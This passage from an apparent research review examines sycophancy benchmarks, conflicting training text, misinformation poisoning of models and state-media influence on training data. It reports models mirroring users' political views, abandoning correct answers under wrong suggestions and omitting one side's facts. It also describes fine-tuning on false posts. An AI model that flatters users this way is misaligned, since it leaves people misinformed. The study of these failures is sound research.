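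A model with a low sycophancy score isn't necessarily neutral, and its answers may still depend on the user. When users asked directly about decriminalising abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 favoured it and Grok 4.2 opposed it, whichever side the user was on. None of the three counts as sycophantic on that topic, but they can't all have been impartial. When users argued, Haiku sometimes took the side opposite the user's.

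#### Science, values and economics

When users asked for its opinion, nearly every model gave supporters and opponents the same answer on five of the six scientific claims: that the Earth is round, that people are changing the climate, that evolution happened, that homeopathy doesn't work and that ivermectin doesn't treat COVID-19. Answers were less consistent on the sixth, that vaccines are safe and effective, possibly because "safe" allows more exceptions than "round" does.

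On many of the value and economic questions, by contrast, models tended to side with the user. Almost every model did so on euthanasia, online betting and veganism. But seven of the nine larger models supported same-sex marriage regardless of who asked, so models don't agree with the user on every question about values.

The models' answers on ivermectin did not shift toward the user's view, even though Brazilians fought bitterly over the drug during the pandemic. Their answers did shift on veganism, which few people get as angry about. A settled answer therefore seems to protect against sycophancy more than a lack of public controversy does.

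That protection weakened when the user argued, and some models shifted toward the user's view on vaccines, climate change and evolution. On 15 topics, including evolution and homeopathy, at least five of the nine larger models behaved differently under argument than under questioning, usually switching from a steady position to mirroring. Mirroring became the norm on abortion, guns, the death penalty and economic policy.

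#### Whether conceding an argument is sycophancy

The rates under argument probably overstate sycophancy on the value questions. The user argues for legal euthanasia for five rounds in one conversation and against it for five rounds in the other, and a thoughtful person who had heard only one side might also concede. The judge also had instructions to look for conceded arguments, because a model rarely states an opinion unless asked, but a model can concede a good point without changing its position.

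A better control would be an undecided user who presents the same arguments as the supporter. If the model's position shifted just as much, the cause would be the arguments rather than the user's loyalties. The undecided user in this study discussed both sides, so the results don't separate the two explanations.

The excuse is weaker for science. Five rounds of argument against evolution contain no good evidence against it, and a model that can answer questions about evolution accurately should be able to explain why the arguments fail.

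Persistence also accounts for part of the effect of direct questioning. The team judged every turn in a sample of 300 conversations. When users asked for an opinion, the share of replies to supporters and opponents that matched the user's side rose from 22% for the first reply to 71% for the fifth. When users argued, it rose from 41% to 78%. Researchers who ask each question once therefore miss much of this agreement.

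Models were somewhat harder to persuade when they already held a position. When a model had stayed neutral with an undecided user, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded it to take a side 83.6% of the time, and the much weaker Sabiazinho-4 did so 77.3% of the time. When the model had already taken a side, Opus reversed its position 71.0% of the time and Sabiazinho-4 58.6%. Skill at arguing made about twice as much difference in the second case.

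#### How reliable the benchmark is

Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations a second time with the same settings, and the verdict matched the first only 79.1% of the time. They therefore put the margin of error on a single topic at about 20%. The true margin is probably larger, because calling a topic sycophantic depends on two verdicts, and either could change. Averages over 38 topics vary much less.

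Qwen3.5, the model that judged the replies, is also one of the 13 models tested. Three other models agreed with its judgments between 77.7% and 90.0% of the time, and most disagreements were over nearly neutral replies. The models could still all make the same mistake, such as reading politeness as agreement with the user.

Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the models, Sabiá-4 and Sabiazinho-4. Neither did well, so there is little sign that the company favoured its own products.

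All the benchmark's conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese, so the rates might differ in other languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* found large effects of language in six small models. In languages with almost no training text, such as Khmer and Lao, sycophancy was 11.1 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1 and 36.4 points higher for Sarvam-M than in languages with plenty of it. Portuguese has plenty of training text, so Khmer speakers may see higher rates than the benchmark's.

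### A stated belief and an instruction to support it

Mentioning a belief puts less pressure on a model than arguing for it does, and much less than telling the model what to conclude. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared mentioning a belief with instructing the model, using six models and ten topics. In every prompt, the user stated a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified," and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Some prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported the belief, or on evidence that challenged it.

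The researchers call it obedience when the answer follows the instruction, and alignment when the answer matches a belief the user has merely stated. They balanced the prompts so that a model with a fixed answer would score 0.5 on both measures, because only half the prompts would point towards its answer. A model that always followed the prompt would score 1.

| Topic | Researchers' category | Obedience | Alignment |
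|---|---|---|---|
| French Revolution harmed society | History | 0.844 | 0.427 |
| Second World War was justified | History | 0.767 | 0.565 |
| Free speech should be forbidden | Opinion | 0.806 | 0.561 |
| Abortion is totally unjustified | Opinion | 0.785 | 0.508 |
| Averroes was the greatest philosopher | Opinion | 0.750 | 0.530 |
| LGBT people should not have equal rights | Opinion | 0.631 | 0.564 |
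| People are the main cause of climate change | Opinion | 0.627 | 0.540 |
| A triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees | Fact | 0.750 | 0.490 |
| Gravity makes objects fall | Fact | 0.680 | 0.481 |
| DNA carries genetic information | Fact | 0.629 | 0.519 |

The instruction had a strong effect on every topic, and the stated belief had hardly any. Even the highest alignment score, 0.565, is what a model would get if it adopted the user's view about 13% of the time and otherwise kept to a fixed answer. Alignment was significantly above 0.5 on only four topics: climate change, free speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. (The paper's table gives philosophy a p-value of 0.990, which doesn't fit a score of 0.530, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.)

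Adas and colleagues conclude that models are less easily led on facts than on opinions, but they count the cause of climate change as an opinion, which blurs the comparison. It is a politicised fact, and its obedience score is the lowest of the ten topics, close to the score for DNA. If it is counted as a fact, average obedience is 0.67 on the four factual topics and 0.76 on the six that call for a judgement. Average alignment is almost the same for both groups, at 0.51 and 0.53.

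Some of the judgement topics aren't contested. Few people think governments should forbid free speech altogether, so a steady answer on that topic is weak evidence of how models handle a real dispute.

Following the user's lead is harder to excuse on settled questions than on contested ones. If the models always gave the true answer when the instruction pointed towards it, a score of 0.75 on triangles means that they gave the false answer about half the time when the instruction pointed away from the true one. The score on DNA implies about a quarter. Some of those answers are less absurd than they sound, because some models brought in spherical and hyperbolic geometry, where a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees. A model might also treat "focus on evidence that challenges my view" as a request for a debating exercise.

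Obedience ranged from 0.586 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.836 for Gemini 3 Pro. For alignment, the table shows significant effects for Qwen 2.5 (0.565) and GPT-5 Nano (0.543), but the discussion lists them as Claude and GPT-5 Nano. The table is more reliable here, since Claude's score of 0.515 is well within the range expected by chance. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

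### Wrong suggestions on factual questions

A user's stated opinion affects a model's answer more when the question is harder than an obvious one, such as whether gravity makes things fall. Seo and colleagues tested 14 models, with between 1 billion and about 400 billion parameters, on 42,608 quiz and exam questions. They asked each question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. Each question has a short, undisputed answer, so a program could mark the replies. Four models sorted the questions by subject, and the team kept only those that all four assigned to the same subject.

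| Subject | Questions | Sycophancy rate | Rate on the easiest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 868 | 0.256 | 0.131 |
| Arts and entertainment | 6,108 | 0.246 | 0.155 |
| People and biography | 6,163 | 0.236 | 0.157 |
| Politics and society | 119 | 0.185 | 0.113 |
| Science and technology | 20,751 | 0.155 | 0.109 |
| Geography | 5,839 | 0.149 | 0.107 |
| Culture and religion | 473 | 0.143 | 0.105 |
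| History | 2,235 | 0.129 | 0.091 |

Models abandoned correct answers about sport twice as often as correct answers about history, although people argue over history at least as bitterly. The rate for politics was slightly below the overall average of 0.195, and the rate for religion was well below it. If controversy alone made models defer to users, the order should have been closer to the reverse.

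Difficulty explains part of the pattern, since the questions on sport, the arts and people were harder. Each question was graded by how many of three reference models could answer it. The 14 models gave up an average of 43.8% of their correct answers on the hardest questions, compared with 12.2% on the easiest. Within each difficulty grade, the differences between subjects were smaller but mostly remained, and they were clearest on the easier questions.

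Seo and colleagues suggest that models are less confident about facts concerning particular people, works and events than about general knowledge, and so rely more on the user. The effect of difficulty fits that explanation, as does the finding that a user's opinion made models more confident on hard questions but not on easy ones.

The wrong suggestions, which a model wrote, could also be responsible, because some were closer to the right answer than others. It may be easier to come up with a believable wrong footballer than a believable wrong chemical element. The team didn't measure how plausible the suggestions were.

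The political result is the least certain in the table because it rests on only 119 questions, about 30 for each of four grades of difficulty. Politics was below average in all four grades, which is mildly reassuring, but another 119 questions might give a different result. The study used only questions with a definite answer, so it covers undisputed details within political subjects, such as who held an office. It does not test how models respond to a user who denies climate change.

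The wording of the prompt greatly affected accuracy. The most damaging version, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", cut average accuracy to 0.28, from about 0.57 with no opinion. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reasonably take that as a request to report what the group thinks, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers to a different question. The next most damaging version, an opinion from an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 0.16. Whether the user claimed to be an expert hardly mattered.

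Larger models gave up fewer correct answers, but they were no better at recovering from their own mistakes. All 14 models have openly available weights, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### What the model knows about the user

A chatbot can adjust its answers to a user who never states a view, if it has enough information about that person to guess one. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both sides of an American policy question, and asked 13 models to comment on them. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives" or "Progressive Left". Others contained a personal argument for one side, and some contained both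 the description and the argument.

Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). A model's susceptibility is the difference between the shift in its score after a conservative cue and the shift after a progressive cue.

The models that moved most for a label tended to move least for a stated opinion, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two rankings across all 13 models. Kimi-K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 for the label and −5.2 for the opinion. The negative gap means it leaned left when the user argued from the right, and right when the user argued from the left. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern, with gaps of 4.6 for the label and 10.3 for the opinion. A benchmark that only has users state opinions would therefore rate Kimi-K2.5 as independent and would not measure how strongly it responds to being told who the user is.

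When a prompt contained both cues, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. When the cues conflicted, models sometimes followed the label instead of the user's argument. For example, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right when it was told that the user was a Committed Conservative, even though the user then argued for the left-leaning side.

The opinions also affected what the comments left out. The judges found that 9% of comments omitted one side's facts or arguments when the prompt contained no cue, compared with 28% when the user stated an opinion and 20% when the prompt gave only a label. Such an omission is a fault even in a value dispute, because it leaves the user less informed.

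Some of the tailoring may have come from the instructions, which included the user's background and the fact that the model was writing for that user. A model could treat that as a request to adapt. On 100 responses that people also rated, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.63, which is good enough for averages but leaves a lot of disagreement about single replies. Every item concerns politics, so there is no settled or neutral subject for comparison.

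Real users seldom tell a chatbot their political affiliation, but months of conversation may reveal it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then tested several models on two tasks, giving them either these conversations or short profiles drawn from them, like those chatbots keep as "memory".

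The first was personal advice, with scenarios from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had made a mistake. With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time, and a memory profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose 15 points even when the history consisted of unrelated, computer-generated conversations, so a long prompt alone may make that model more sycophantic.

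For the second task, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each suggested a government policy on ten political topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely the suggestions matched their views. Giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its suggestions were rated a quarter to a half of a point closer to the student's views than when it couldn't identify them.

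The students rated both how well the model understood them and how well its answers matched their views. A student who liked the chatbot might have rated it generously on both, which would produce some of the link between the two ratings without any mirroring. The result is still plausible, because a model needs some information about a user's views to lean towards them. If it holds up, a new user and a long-standing one could ask the same question about abortion and get answers with different slants, even if neither had mentioned their views in that conversation.

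### When giving way is reasonable

Giving way to a user is sometimes right. Seo and colleagues also found that when a model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested the correct one, the model switched to it 52.8% of the time. It gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 19.5% of the time.

Their averages allow a rough comparison of the gains and losses. On its own, a model would get 57 of 100 questions right.

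| | User always right | User always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers at first | 57 | 57 |
| Correct answers lost | 3 | 11 |
| Wrong answers put right | 23 | 4 |
| Correct answers in the end | 77 | 50 |

If the user is right half the time, the model would get about 63 or 64 answers right, more than it gets alone. It would break even with a user who is right about a quarter of the time. So on ordinary facts, a model would often be less accurate if its users' views had no effect on its answers.

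The case for giving way to a user looks weaker when the facts are politicised. People who accept that vaccines are safe have little reason to argue with a chatbot that says so. Most people who do argue reject the expert view, so they will usually be wrong, and giving way to them will usually make the answer less accurate. The statement "I don't believe that" also adds no evidence about vaccines. A good reply might address the user's particular worry or change its tone, but it should keep the facts the same.

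On an open question, a user may bring up something worth considering, such as a recent vaping trial the model hasn't seen, and the model should then become more or less confident. To distinguish this from sycophancy, an evaluator can have an undecided user mention the same trial. If the model's confidence changes more for a user who already believes vaping is harmless, the extra change is deference to that user's view.

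Chatbots have the most room to adapt to users in disputes about values. Someone who believes that all killing is wrong may want help working out what that implies for euthanasia, and a chatbot that reasons from that belief is doing what the user asked. Jain and colleagues think some such mirroring may be useful in personal advice but inappropriate in political discussion. It becomes a problem when the model presents the result as its own conclusion, because a supporter and an opponent of euthanasia could each believe that an impartial adviser had considered the question and agreed with them.

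Training a model to disagree more is a risky remedy for these problems. Buchan tried a crude version on Llama 3 by adjusting the numbers inside the model in the direction that separates disagreement from agreement. The model's agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had sided with everyone, but its agreement with true statements on the best-established facts also fell by about 20%. It also became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round.

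## What conflicting training text teaches a model

When a model learns from texts that contradict each other, the basic stage of training gives no indication of which are right. If models do worse on contested topics, these contradictions are an obvious possible cause.

### How next-word training handles disagreement

Suppose that 70% of the texts about the border town in Anna and Ben's dispute say that soldiers killed 40 civilians (answer A), and 30% say 300 (answer B). During training, the model processes these texts one at a time.

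1. A program shows the model the start of a sentence, such as "The number of civilians killed was".
2. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (word piece). The probabilities add up to 1.
3. The program looks up the token that really comes next in the text and calculates a penalty, called the loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a token the model thought unlikely produces a large loss.
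4. The program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the same token would get a higher probability next time.

Training on a text that gives the figure as 40 raises the probability that the model outputs 40 and lowers the probability that it outputs 300, and training on a text that gives 300 does the reverse. The training process doesn't include checking either figure against what happened in 1944.

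If the model gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its average loss over all the texts, known as the cross-entropy, is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$-\frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.7(1-q) = 0.3q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.7$$

| Probability the model gives to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
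| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. Near-certainty about A raises the model's overall loss even if A is true, because the loss is heavy on the 30% of texts that give 300.

How often the model is right depends on how it uses these probabilities to choose an answer. It can always pick the more likely answer, or it can sample, which means choosing at random according to the probabilities.

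| | Correct if A is true | Correct if A is a popular error |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the likelier answer | 100% | 0% |
| Samples | 70% | 30% |

A model that always picks the likelier answer gives the same answer every time, even if only a modest majority of the training text supports it. This helps if the majority is right and does the most harm if it is wrong. A model that samples its answers is inconsistent. Two people who ask it about the town would get the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 96% for a fact on which 98% of texts agree.

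Conflicting training text doesn't necessarily harm calibration. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.7 is well calibrated if, across many such disputes, the majority is right 70% of the time. The same model will look overconfident on a set of popular myths and underconfident on questions where the majority is nearly always right.

The 70/30 result also assumes that nothing earlier in a text shows which answer is coming. If texts that call the soldiers "liberators" nearly always say 40, the model can lower its loss by giving 40 a much higher probability after that word, so the wording of a question can change the model's answer.

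### Famous disputes and obscure facts

Models could instead be more reliable on contested topics than on uncontested ones, because people write a great deal about famous disputes and models make most of their mistakes on rarely mentioned facts.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered quiz questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The paper also reports evidence that the link is causal.

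*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a mathematical reason why models get rare facts wrong. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model either saw it in training or has to guess. The paper shows that a well-calibrated base model will invent such facts at a rate close to the share that appear exactly once in its training text. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

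This result holds even if the training text contains no errors, so it concerns missing information rather than disagreement. The paper finds no statistical reason for basic training to make a model invent answers about facts that appear more than once in that text. Similarly, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models rarely give the wrong date for a famous birthday such as Einstein's.

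Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, found that newer models still struggle with obscure facts. In one experiment, they asked models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, science and research papers. Some questions were about real but little-known things, such as paintings in local galleries, and others were about things the researchers had made up. On art and research papers, where they could compare the two, the models tended to guess about the obscure items but were more likely to decline when an item didn't exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure painting because it leaves a few traces in the training text, while an invented one leaves none. The subject area seemed to make little difference.

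The main test by Fan and colleagues has harder questions, and half of its research questions are based on papers with 30 citations or fewer. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of its claims and answers without web search and in 30% with it. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on an older test about well-documented topics. Obscure topics don't explain the whole gap, because a claim also fails the new test if the source the model cites doesn't support it.

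A model can be more reliable on a disputed fact that is widely covered than on an undisputed one that is rarely mentioned. Ten thousand texts about a famous massacre, split 70/30 between two death tolls, teach a model both figures and roughly how common each is. If the majority is right and the model picks the likelier answer, it will be right every time. A single undisputed sentence about a village mill may teach it nothing. The worst case is an obscure dispute, like the one over the border town, where a handful of texts could give the model a skewed picture of the disagreement or none at all.

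### Training models on contradictions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training copies the proportions by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The errors were random in one version, while in another they all followed a single false rule, so the wrong answers were consistent with each other. In both versions, half the solutions were correct.

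A model that merely copied the proportions would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. With a consistent false rule, the share was about 49%. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Training therefore gave the truth a modest advantage over scattered mistakes but usually none over a consistent falsehood. (One false rule, which altered only the first step of a calculation, was an exception.)

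When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones in the training text, the models usually preferred the false ones. They did so in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when false solutions made up 80%.

Krestnikov also shows why earlier experiments exaggerated models' preference for the truth. If half the texts give the right answer and the other half are split evenly between ten wrong ones, a model that copies those proportions gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong one 5%. It favors the right answer over any single wrong one without distinguishing true from false. The same effect may favor the right answer on real topics, since misprints differ from each other. It doesn't weaken a conspiracy theory, because its supporters repeat the same story.

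In a test on 20,000 English Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version slightly less than half the time. This suggests the finding isn't limited to mathematics, though the models were tiny and a swapped country name is much cruder than a real historical dispute.

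#### Adding falsehoods to a trained model

Companies often update an existing model with new text, and what the model already knows could protect it from false statements in that text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested this on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models further on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of false statements.

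| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, at most about 64% |

The models gave the false answer less often than it appeared in the new text, presumably because they had already seen the right answer many times. Roughly 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, dropping only slightly at the highest levels of contradiction. The contradictions mostly led the models to give wrong answers instead of right ones, and didn't make them more evasive.

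These facts were undisputed, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used a real, politicised case. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

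Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text in this stage. The researchers then gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arrests for arson |
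|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 requests didn't mention arson, and replies to those contained 13 of the 15 false assertions. The models often failed to reproduce the exact number but still repeated the story. When the researchers corrected the number to 24 but left the misleading wording about arrests, models still asserted the arrests. Checking only the number could therefore miss a false story in a model's answers. The three repetitions produced 5, 2 and 8 false assertions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

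A second experiment shows that contradictory text can make a model's answer depend on how someone asks the question. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. On direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. A program then used each model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, to pick the capital from eight cards. The false training made the program pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

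These amounts of false text are hard to compare with those in ordinary training. False posts make up far less than 1.76% of a full training set, but people may repeat them for years, and correct reports appear alongside them.

### Learning which sources to trust

If a model could tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, it wouldn't have to follow the majority. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether models could learn to tell the difference. The researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two news sources, along with examples of how some of the chatbots behaved. The examples matched one source more often than the other. For chatbots without examples, the models learned to recall the description from the more reliable source.

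In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) removed every ordinary clue about the source and marked statements with one of two meaningless strings of letters. One string marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training text, and the other marked statements that contradicted it. When the researchers later trained the model on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

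Real text contains stronger clues, such as style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. After training on equal numbers of each version, Llama 2 preferred the details from newspaper-style texts to those from novel-style texts 63.9% of the time, and to those from social media posts 60.7% of the time. It also preferred details from well-spelled texts to those from badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time.

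Li and colleagues think models favour a style because texts in that style usually agree with most other texts. To test this, they added biographies that agreed with either the newspaper or the novel. When both had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When the added texts agreed with the novel nine times as often as with the newspaper, the model preferred novels instead.

This kind of trust would help a model reject a badly spelled rumour that contradicts everything else. It offers less protection from a popular error, because a source that repeats the error agrees with the majority and so looks reliable. Inaccurate articles can also look reliable because they are formal and have citations, like the Croatian Wikipedia's articles on the Ustaše.

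On real disputed claims, larger models seem to side with reliable publishers more often. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) compared answers from versions of Google's PaLM 2 with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. As the models got bigger, agreement rose from near chance to as much as 80%. This suggests that large models do more than count how often each claim appears, though the fact-checkers' own articles may have been in the training text.

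Repetition also affects models when they read conflicting passages while answering. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating information from the less preferred source could reverse this. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favoured the reliable source. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

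### Questions made from edit wars

If disagreement in training text makes models less certain, their answers should vary more on facts that people dispute. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this with Wikipedia's edit history. They searched the articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for reverts that restored a single word. The restored word and the one it replaced became the two possible answers to a question. They removed anonymous edits and synonyms, had people check the rest, and were left with 694 disputed questions.

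The study asked three models each question ten times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. It also gave the models a Wikipedia passage containing one answer, to see whether a model that had given a different answer would switch to it.

| Model | Variation, undisputed | Variation, disputed | Switched to passage, undisputed | Switched to passage, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.7 | 19.0 | 78% | 64% |
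| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 12.4 | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.4 | 10.4 | 61% | 60% |

Only two of the three models varied somewhat more on disputed facts. Marjanović and colleagues conclude more firmly that passages have less influence on disputed facts, but that difference is also tiny for Qwen2.

The models are small and old, and the undisputed questions are a poor comparison group because most concern obscure subjects. Without a passage, the models answered only 9% to 13% of them correctly. Models also give scattered answers when they have never learned a fact, so this comparison could hide much of the effect of disagreement.

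### Political content in training text

On value disputes, the proportions of opposing views in the training text could slant a model's answers, though they can't make them wrong. Most companies keep their training text secret, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training text is public. Two language models classified a large sample of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

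Only about 5% of the documents used for basic training were political. Among those, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The true ratio may be higher, because the classifier misclassified left-leaning documents as neutral more often than right-leaning ones.

The team then compared the text with the models' answers to 239 policy statements, grouped into eight issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation between the text's position and the model's was 0.88. It was already 0.92 for the base version of OLMo 3, before it was tuned as an assistant.

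These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than they look, because each rests on eight issues. The different collections of training text also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's answers would match another model's training text about as well as its own. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show that changing the text would change the answers.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) came closer to showing cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of 189.5 million Chinese-language documents for state media by checking which documents shared many five-word sequences with articles scripted by the state or published on the Communist Party's study app. They also ran training experiments and tested commercial models. They report that the commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders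 and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The team also tested models in the languages of 37 countries, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026). Answers were more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how a government could shift the proportions in the training text without access to the companies that train models. It could silence one side at home, so that the other side's text makes up more of what is online.

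Supporters of a government may also try to influence training text on purpose. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. This doesn't show how many of the articles get through developers' filters or whether they change any model's answers.

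### Disputed territory in different languages

A model's answer on a territorial dispute can change with the language of the question. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a test of such disputes. In one example, a model assigned a territory to Spain when the question was in Spanish or English, and to Morocco when it was in Arabic. The researchers call this geopolitical bias, a tendency to report geographical facts differently depending on the language.

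Next-word training can teach a model to give different answers in different languages, even if the model learns correctly. Suppose that 1,000 texts name the country an island belongs to, either A or B. Of the 800 texts in English, 640 name A. Of the 200 in country B's language, only 60 do. Overall, 70% of the texts name A. But the language of the question helps predict the answer, so the model predicts best by giving A a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.3 in B's language. If it always picks the more likely answer, it will answer A in English and B in B's language.

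A model's weaker Arabic could also make its answers inconsistent, but it wouldn't explain why they match the side that speaks the language being used. Differences between the training text in each language could explain that pattern, and could also explain the higher praise for China's leaders in Chinese.

If a chatbot's answer about who governs the territory changes with the language of the question, that is clearly a fault, because the correct answer is the same in every language. Who ought to govern it is partly a dispute about values, but a chatbot can still give everyone the same reply, for example that Spain administers the territory and Morocco claims it.

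### Wikipedia as training text, source and answer key

A false sentence in Wikipedia can matter because models learn from Wikipedia, search tools retrieve it, and researchers often grade models' answers against it.

A hoax Wikipedia article credited the toaster to an invented Scottish inventor. While the hoax was online, a model trained on the article could have learned his name, and a chatbot that searched for the answer could have found it there. A test that used the article as its answer key would have marked his name correct and penalised a model that named someone else.

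Fan and colleagues describe an earlier test, HalluLens, that builds its questions from Wikipedia because most leading models have probably trained on it. They point out that a model may have learned something different from another source, so a mismatch with Wikipedia doesn't prove the model made its answer up. In their own test, Claude cited encyclopedic sources considerably more often than GPT did. Saeed and Razniewski also checked their models' articles against Wikipedia, and Marjanović and colleagues took both their questions and answers from it. Some of those answers must be wrong, given the contradictions Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia.

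A faulty answer key matters most when comparing contested and uncontested topics. Suppose Wikipedia is wrong on 3% of the facts in an uncontested set of questions and 10% in a contested set. One model gives Wikipedia's answer to every question, and another knows every correct answer.

| | Uncontested: test score | Uncontested: true accuracy | Contested: test score | Contested: true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
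| Copies Wikipedia | 100% | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| Always right | 97% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The test would miss a real gap in one model and report a false gap of 7 points in the other. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, but the example shows why small differences are hard to trust in studies that use Wikipedia as the answer key. Checking answers against independent sources, such as archives or official records, would avoid this problem.

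### How much of a gap training text can explain

Conflicting text probably accounts for few factual errors on famous contested topics. It leads a model to a wrong answer mainly when the false version is more common than the true one, or when hardly anyone has written about the subject. Widely debunked falsehoods meet neither condition. The experiments that produced errors used high concentrations of false text, so they show that contradictions can mislead a model but don't measure how often this happens.

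Conflicting training text is a more convincing explanation for answers that vary. A model trained to predict the next word should split its probabilities between answers when its training text disagrees, which would fit the middling splits that Moore and colleagues found in the base version of Llama 3. Its answers should also change with the language or wording of the question and, on value disputes, lean towards the views of the people who write the most.

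Researchers could use an open model with public training text to test directly whether conflicting text or rarity better explains its mistakes. For several hundred facts, they could count how many documents mention each one and what share give the true version, then see which number better predicts the model's mistakes. If mistakes depended on the number of documents and not on the share that were correct, rarity would be the better explanation.

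Training text could also produce some sycophancy, because people who state an opinion online often get replies from people who share it. But it can't easily explain why Mistral Large 3 mirrored users so much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Nogueira and colleagues' test. The two models' developers don't publish their training text, but Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same political positions in the public collections they studied, even where the collections shared no documents. If the private collections are as alike, most of the difference between the two models must come from what their developers did after the basic training.

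## What preference tuning changes

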